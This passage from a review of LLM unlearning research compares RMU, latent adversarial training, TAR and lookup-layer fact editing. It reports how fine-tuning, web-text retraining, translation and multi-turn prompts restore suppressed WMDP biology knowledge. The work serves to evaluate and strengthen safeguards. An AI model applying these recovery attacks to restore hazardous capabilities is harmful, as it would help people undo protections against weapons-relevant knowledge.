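Adding latent adversarial training to RMU had small side effects: it lowered scores by 1.2 percentage points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval, another test of general ability. But the method was hard to tune. Results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation, and too strong an adversary could stop RMU from unlearning at all. The team worked only with models under 10 billion parameters. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that the method removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour. The relearning figures justify that caution, because a model that had lost the circuitry should not recover most of its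 score from two examples.

### Do the gains hold up?

Researchers have since reused parts of the *Eight Methods* approach. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for example, cites *Eight Methods* for its translation and relearning tests. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, adapted several tests from *Eight Methods* and added retraining on ordinary web text. RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology from 66.3% to 14.6%, which is below chance because the model often gave no answer. The most effective rewording, a translation into Hindi, raised accuracy only to 29.3%, and much of that gain came from the model answering more often. Retraining on web text restored accuracy to 65.7%, so an attacker doesn't need dangerous documents to reverse this kind of unlearning.

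*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods under eleven attacks. Three of its authors, including Aidan Ewart, had worked with Guo on latent adversarial training. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after the most effective prompt attacks and the most effective attacks on activations or weights. The last column gives scores on a test of conversational ability, where higher is better.

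| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

At most 16 steps of further training undid every unlearning method that left the model useful. TAR, which trains a model to resist tampering, was much harder to undo, but it left the model barely fluent.

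Latent adversarial training made RMU worse here on all three measures of biology knowledge. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared twelve methods in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, and latent adversarial training was the only one designed for robustness that did not reliably improve on its simpler counterpart. They argue that it gives only "local robustness", meaning that the model resists perturbations like those used in training but is still vulnerable to other changes.

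Both teams used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Fan and colleagues took many of their settings from Che and colleagues, so the two results are only partly independent. The method is also sensitive to tuning, and better settings might change the outcome. Still, the advantage that the original experiments reported in 2024 on Zephyr-7B has not carried over reliably to another model.

### What a low score can hide

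RMU has done fairly well against attackers who can only write prompts. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked unlearned Llama models to reconsider their answers, without saying whether they were right. Accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 25.0% to 41.5% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, but stayed at about 27% for the RMU model. The RMU model also rarely changed its answer when told it was wrong, so Pan and Wang suspect that its stable accuracy reflects rigidity rather than deeper forgetting.

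Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) found a similar pattern in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. On Llama-3-8B, their strongest prompt-based attack raised RMU's biology score only from 25.0% to 28.1%. But accuracy on harmless questions close to the forbidden topics fell from 100% to 26%, which is about chance, so RMU seems to have blocked the surrounding material too. *Eight Methods* looked for this kind of damage in its test of related subjects, and a broad exam like MMLU can easily miss it. The new test has only 100 biology questions, which a language model wrote and no biologist checked, but a 74-point fall is too large to blame on a few bad questions.

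Multiple-choice tests can also make a broken model look like one that has forgotten. In an example from Fan and colleagues, RMU and negative preference optimisation, a gentler relative of gradient ascent, both switched a model from the right option to the same wrong one. When asked to answer in words, the model trained with negative preference optimisation produced a meaningless string of repeated characters. In their wider comparison, models trained with methods in this family often kept respectable multiple-choice scores but lost much of their ability to write coherent answers.

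Tests can also make unlearning look worse than it is. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on quiz questions about fictional authors invented after its release. Its accuracy also rose on held-back questions whose answers it could not have known, so the quiz evidently contained patterns that helped with guessing. This weakens the case for relearning tests that train on some facts and check others. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), for example, training on 10% or 30% of the forget set substantially restored accuracy after each of five unlearning methods.

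Feng and colleagues also object to long, computer-optimised attack prompts because these might supply the answers instead of recovering them from the model. They estimate that a 100-token prompt can carry about 1,500 bits of information, roughly enough to encode the correct WMDP answers that one such attack had elicited.

Their objection applies to the Harry Potter relearning test, where 8,000 sentences could teach the model a great deal. It is much weaker against the two-example result, because that training used passages of text instead of quiz questions, and far too few of them to teach the subject.

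### Later defences

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, developed another defence that uses an adversary inside the model. They criticise targeted latent adversarial training for assuming that dangerous activations lie within a fixed distance of the current ones. In the adversarial version of their method, the first third of the layers acts as the attacker and learns new internal representations of harmful instructions that still produce harmful output. The middle third then learns to treat those instructions like harmless ones. The weight updates come only from the instruction part of the text, so that training changes how the model interprets a request and not just how it replies.

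They report blocking over 99% of one type of jailbreak, and a variant of the method brought WMDP cybersecurity accuracy close to chance with negligible loss elsewhere. Their baselines include RMU but not targeted latent adversarial training, so it is unclear which of the two adversarial methods is better. Their stated aim is to prevent the "harmful expression of knowledge", which a model could achieve while retaining the knowledge.

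Further training is still the hardest attack to resist. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 steps of it restored nearly all WMDP biology performance, and none of the tested methods, old or new, was robust. The paper suggests saving the weight change that produced the unlearning and adding it again after each round of training. A company that lets customers retrain its model on its own servers could do this cheaply, but it couldn't do it to weights that someone has already downloaded.

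## Editing the layers where facts are looked up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo and colleagues apply a fairly ordinary training method only to the parts of the model that seem to supply a fact. They expect a fact changed at its source to be harder to recover than one blocked on its way to the output.

The October 2024 version of the paper uses Gemma-7B for the athletes and Gemma-2-9B for CounterFact, a broader collection of facts. The December 2024 version adds Llama-3-8B, averages most results over all three models and uses a stricter relearning test. The abstract was still the same at ICML 2025, where Guo and colleagues added a lay summary in which they say they aim to "fully remove knowledge from the weights".

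### Two stages of recall

Much of the evidence for separate lookup and extraction stages comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave GPT-2 and GPT-J sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" and blocked the last position from attending to the subject's name, a few layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, so information about the subject must reach the end of the sentence in those layers.

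They also converted the vector at the end of the name into a ranked list of words. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's top words included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", although the model had not yet reached the part of the sentence that specified an attribute. Early MLP layers had added most of this information. In about 70% of cases, attention heads in the upper layers then extracted the requested attribute.

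If a developer edits only the extraction stage, "basketball" still enters the residual stream at LeBron James's name, and a different question format or a little retraining may let the model extract it another way. Editing the lookup stage instead should put the new sport in the residual stream, whatever the later layers do with it.

This argument assumes that the later layers do not also store the fact. Geva and colleagues give some reason to doubt that, since they found that the extracting heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights.

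### Does it help to know where a fact is?

Earlier researchers had also chosen which layers to edit by locating facts, and Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the locating didn't help. They examined causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, GPT-J completes a sentence about the city where the Space Needle is. Adding random noise to the name lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations $v$ in a group of layers and measure how much of the probability returns:

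$$\text{effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised name},\, v) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised name})$$

A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact. If so, they should also be good layers to edit.

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts with ROME, a method that edits one MLP matrix. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Results were similar when they erased facts instead of replacing them. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply.

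Guo and colleagues accept this criticism of causal tracing. They introduce the term "output tracing" for methods that choose components by their measured effect on the model's final answer. The term would also cover the search for the 46 lying heads. In their view, such methods tend to pick extraction components, which act directly on the output and serve many facts at once. They propose looking instead for the components that build the intermediate representation.

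The two papers also measure success differently. Hase and colleagues mainly checked whether the model gave the new answer to the original sentence, and also tested rewordings of it. An edit that overrides the old fact but leaves it in place can pass both checks. Guo and colleagues designed their tests to catch that kind of edit, so both papers could be right.

### Finding and training the lookup layers

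For the athletes, the team trained a probe at each layer to predict the sport. The probes' accuracy rose sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models, so the team treated the MLP layers in that range as the lookup stage. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected the information about the sport, but the team left them out because earlier work had attributed most of the lookup to the MLP layers.

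This method doesn't work for CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn. The team instead used path patching, which changes the signal along only one connection between two components. They first found the attention heads and MLP layers with a strong direct effect on the gap between the scores for the right answer and a wrong one, and treated these as the extraction stage. Then they patched the connections from each MLP layer to those components and kept the layers that changed the gap most. In the October version, these were layers 3–5, 7–10 and 14–17 of Gemma-2-9B.

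The second method is more like output tracing than the paper's terminology suggests. Both methods score layers by their effect on the answer, but the second counts only the effect that passes through the extraction components.

To edit a fact, the team minimised the same three penalties as in unlearning, except that the first was for not giving the new answer. They trained only the chosen MLP layers. For comparison, they also tried training the whole model, all the MLP layers, components chosen by output tracing or components chosen at random.

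Hase and colleagues found that early-to-middle MLP layers are the best place to edit, regardless of what causal tracing shows. Layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B's 28 fit that rule quite well, so a developer could have picked much the same layers without any probes. Neither 2024 version tests a fixed block of early MLP layers for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the analysis of the lookup stage contributed.

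### Forgetting basketball

In the October version, Guo and colleagues trained Gemma-7B to forget the sport of every basketball player. They tested it on basketball players they had kept out of training, using the sentence format from training and multiple-choice questions, an idea they took partly from *Eight Methods*. The options were football, baseball, basketball and golf, so random guessing would score 25%. Lower scores are better in the first two columns of results, and higher scores in the last two.

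| Weights trained | Trained prompt | Multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 1.000 | 0.602 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.998 | 0.611 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.980 | 0.612 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.985 | 0.595 |
| All MLP layers | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.994 | 0.606 |
| Fact lookup layers | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.995 | 0.613 |

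Results on the trained prompt can be misleading. After training on the parts of the model located with attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, the model never completed the sentence with "basketball" but still chose basketball in 76.7% of the multiple-choice questions. After training on the lookup layers, it completed the sentence with "basketball" 0.2% of the time and chose basketball in 11.0% of the questions.

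Much of that improvement is possible without knowing where the facts are. Training all the MLP layers lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 27.9%, and training the whole model lowered it to 19.6%. With lookup training, accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower than with whole-model training, and the MMLU score was 1.8 points higher.

It is also doubtful that the 11.0% accuracy represents forgetting, because a score this far below chance suggests that the model is avoiding the correct answer. Avoidance is easy to learn here because the retained athletes all play baseball or football. A model that never answered "basketball" would get every basketball player wrong without losing any accuracy on the retain set. The results on the test players also suggest avoidance. Deleting facts one by one would not have affected players whom the model never saw in training, so the training must have changed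 something that basketball players have in common.

An experiment with 16 athletes from all three sports avoids this problem. The team replaced each athlete's sport with golf, after which the lookup-edited model chose the old sport in 10.8% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 15.5% for whole-model training and 16.6% for all MLP layers. That difference is about one athlete in 16. The side effects differed more clearly, with MMLU scores of 0.611 after the lookup edit and about 0.573 after the other two.

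Output tracing appeared to do very badly in this experiment, where its models chose the old sport about 90% of the time or more. But those models also gave the old sport 45% to 59% of the time on the trained prompt, so the edits had not fully worked even there. The October experiments used the same learning rate for every method. The December comparisons are fairer because the team tuned the rate, and found that the best value depended strongly on which components they trained.

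### Three models and a stricter test

In the December version, Guo and colleagues edited 16 or 64 athletes in each model, giving each athlete one of the other two sports. All the methods did about equally well on the prompt used in training. Only the lookup edits carried over to multiple-choice questions to a meaningful degree, with accuracy at choosing the new sport over 40% higher than with the other methods. This is the best evidence for editing the lookup layers, because a model that only avoids the old answer can score low on it without being able to choose the right replacement.

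Lookup edits lost most of their advantage when the team trained the model to answer that every player of one sport plays golf. That edit needs only a general rule, such as answering "golf" wherever the model would have answered "basketball", and training can install such a rule almost anywhere in the model. On CounterFact, lookup edits again did best in multiple choice. In the October version's results for 16 edited facts on Gemma-2-9B, the model chose the old answer 29.5% of the time after a lookup edit, 41.1% after whole-model training and 48.1% after an edit to the parts chosen by causal tracing.

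To test relearning, the October version retrained the models on only two athletes, much like the two-example test of latent adversarial training. For the basketball models, both were basketball players, so the retraining could simply have taught the model to say "basketball" again. The December version instead retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

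However, the December appendix describes whole-model training, all-MLP training and even random selections as "competitive" with lookup editing on this test. The large gap is between lookup editing and output tracing, so the result is better evidence against output tracing than for editing the lookup layers. The test also failed to distinguish the methods elsewhere. When the team edited a whole sport, models regained 100% under every method, which is expected because all the answers are the same. On CounterFact, models regained no more than 7% under any method, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the attack was too weak.

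### Looking for the old sport inside the model

The probe results were similar. After output-tracing edits, probes could recover the old sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After lookup edits, they recovered it much less often, and their predictions shifted fairly steadily towards the new sport from layer to layer. On Gemma-2-9B, though, whole-model and all-MLP training did about as well as lookup edits.

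Part of this result follows from where the edits are. Editing a late layer cannot change the activations in earlier layers, so probes there are bound to find the old sport. This does show that the information is still in the model, as Guo and colleagues argue. The low probe readings after lookup edits are weaker evidence that the information was removed, because a linear probe can detect only what reaches the activations in a simple form.

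The team also tried to show directly that other methods concentrate on extraction. They trained masks that switch off about 6 million weights to edit CounterFact facts, then counted how many of those weights were in each part of the model. The whole-model mask switched off 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads and 0.10% in the lookup layers, which fits their explanation. But the causal-tracing mask switched off almost equal shares in the two stages: 0.11% in the extraction heads, 0.15% in the extraction MLPs and 0.13% in the lookup layers.

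These figures don't match the relearning results very well. Whole-model training focused most heavily on the extraction heads, yet it resisted relearning much better than causal tracing did. The comparison is rough, since the masks edited facts from CounterFact and the relearning test used facts about athletes. Still, it suggests that whether an edit targets lookup or extraction only partly explains how well it resists relearning.

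### Has the information left the weights?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948, and a model has lost this information only if its weights would be no different, apart from random variation, had the answer been 1949. In symbols,

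$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning process. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

They estimate this with the relearning test that Guo and colleagues borrowed, because nobody can calculate it for a large model. On Llama-3-8B, they tried RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent with a retain penalty. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

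One of their experiments directly supports the case against editing late layers. They trained only the first half of a model's layers to teach it invented birthdays, then trained only the second half to make it unlearn some of them. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining the model on some of these birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. The first half had kept the information throughout, and the unlearning had trained the second half to suppress it.

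It doesn't follow that editing the early layers removes a fact. The relearning test in *Mechanistic Unlearning* is also much milder than Deeb and Roger's original. They retrained on 628 facts, tried six learning rates and kept the best result, while Guo and colleagues retrained on half of a set of 16 or 64 athletes for 20 iterations. Models edited at the lookup layers might not do nearly as well on the original test.

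Deeb and Roger also point out that their test can miss information if the model hides each fact in a separate place. Lookup editing could conceivably cause this by adding a separate override for each athlete's name, in which case removing the overrides for some athletes might not expose the facts about the rest. A recovery of 20% would then partly reflect how the edits are stored.

### Later work on where to intervene

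*Mechanistic Unlearning* covers facts that link one name to one answer, whereas a dangerous ability may draw on many facts and several steps of reasoning. It also requires someone to identify the relevant layers by hand for each kind of fact. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) partly address both limitations in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*. They try to remove a reasoning ability that models gained through reinforcement learning, and they use an automatic ranking to choose which weights to change. Their method updates only selected attention matrices and does much less collateral damage than training the whole model. The models they tested have under 2 billion parameters, but the result suggests that MLP lookup layers are not the only useful target for removing a skill.

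Shen et al. (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, narrow the target further, to a single matrix, and report that their method withstands attackers who have access to the model's internals. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report, also recommends limiting what the updates disrupt. In its experiments with many unlearning methods, further training typically restored the lost abilities almost at once, but more selective updates held up better.

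Research on fact editing has found similar problems. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, warn that edits can be "superficial". *The Anatomy of an Edit* compares successful edits with failed ones and finds that attention in the middle and late layers does most to promote the new answer. This might mean ordinary edits work mainly on extraction, as Guo and colleagues believe, but it doesn't show where the change began. Attention would also promote the new answer if an edited lookup layer had supplied it.

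People often quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The rounding may also undo an edit that changed the weights only slightly. Neither 2024 version of *Mechanistic Unlearning* tests for this.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes SGTM, a method that confines chosen knowledge to particular parameters during pretraining, so that the developer can later remove them without searching for the knowledge. An attacker needed seven times as many steps of further training to restore the knowledge as after RMU. This is a sizeable improvement, although knowledge removed with RMU is easy to restore. SGTM has to be used during pretraining, so it can't help with models that already exist.
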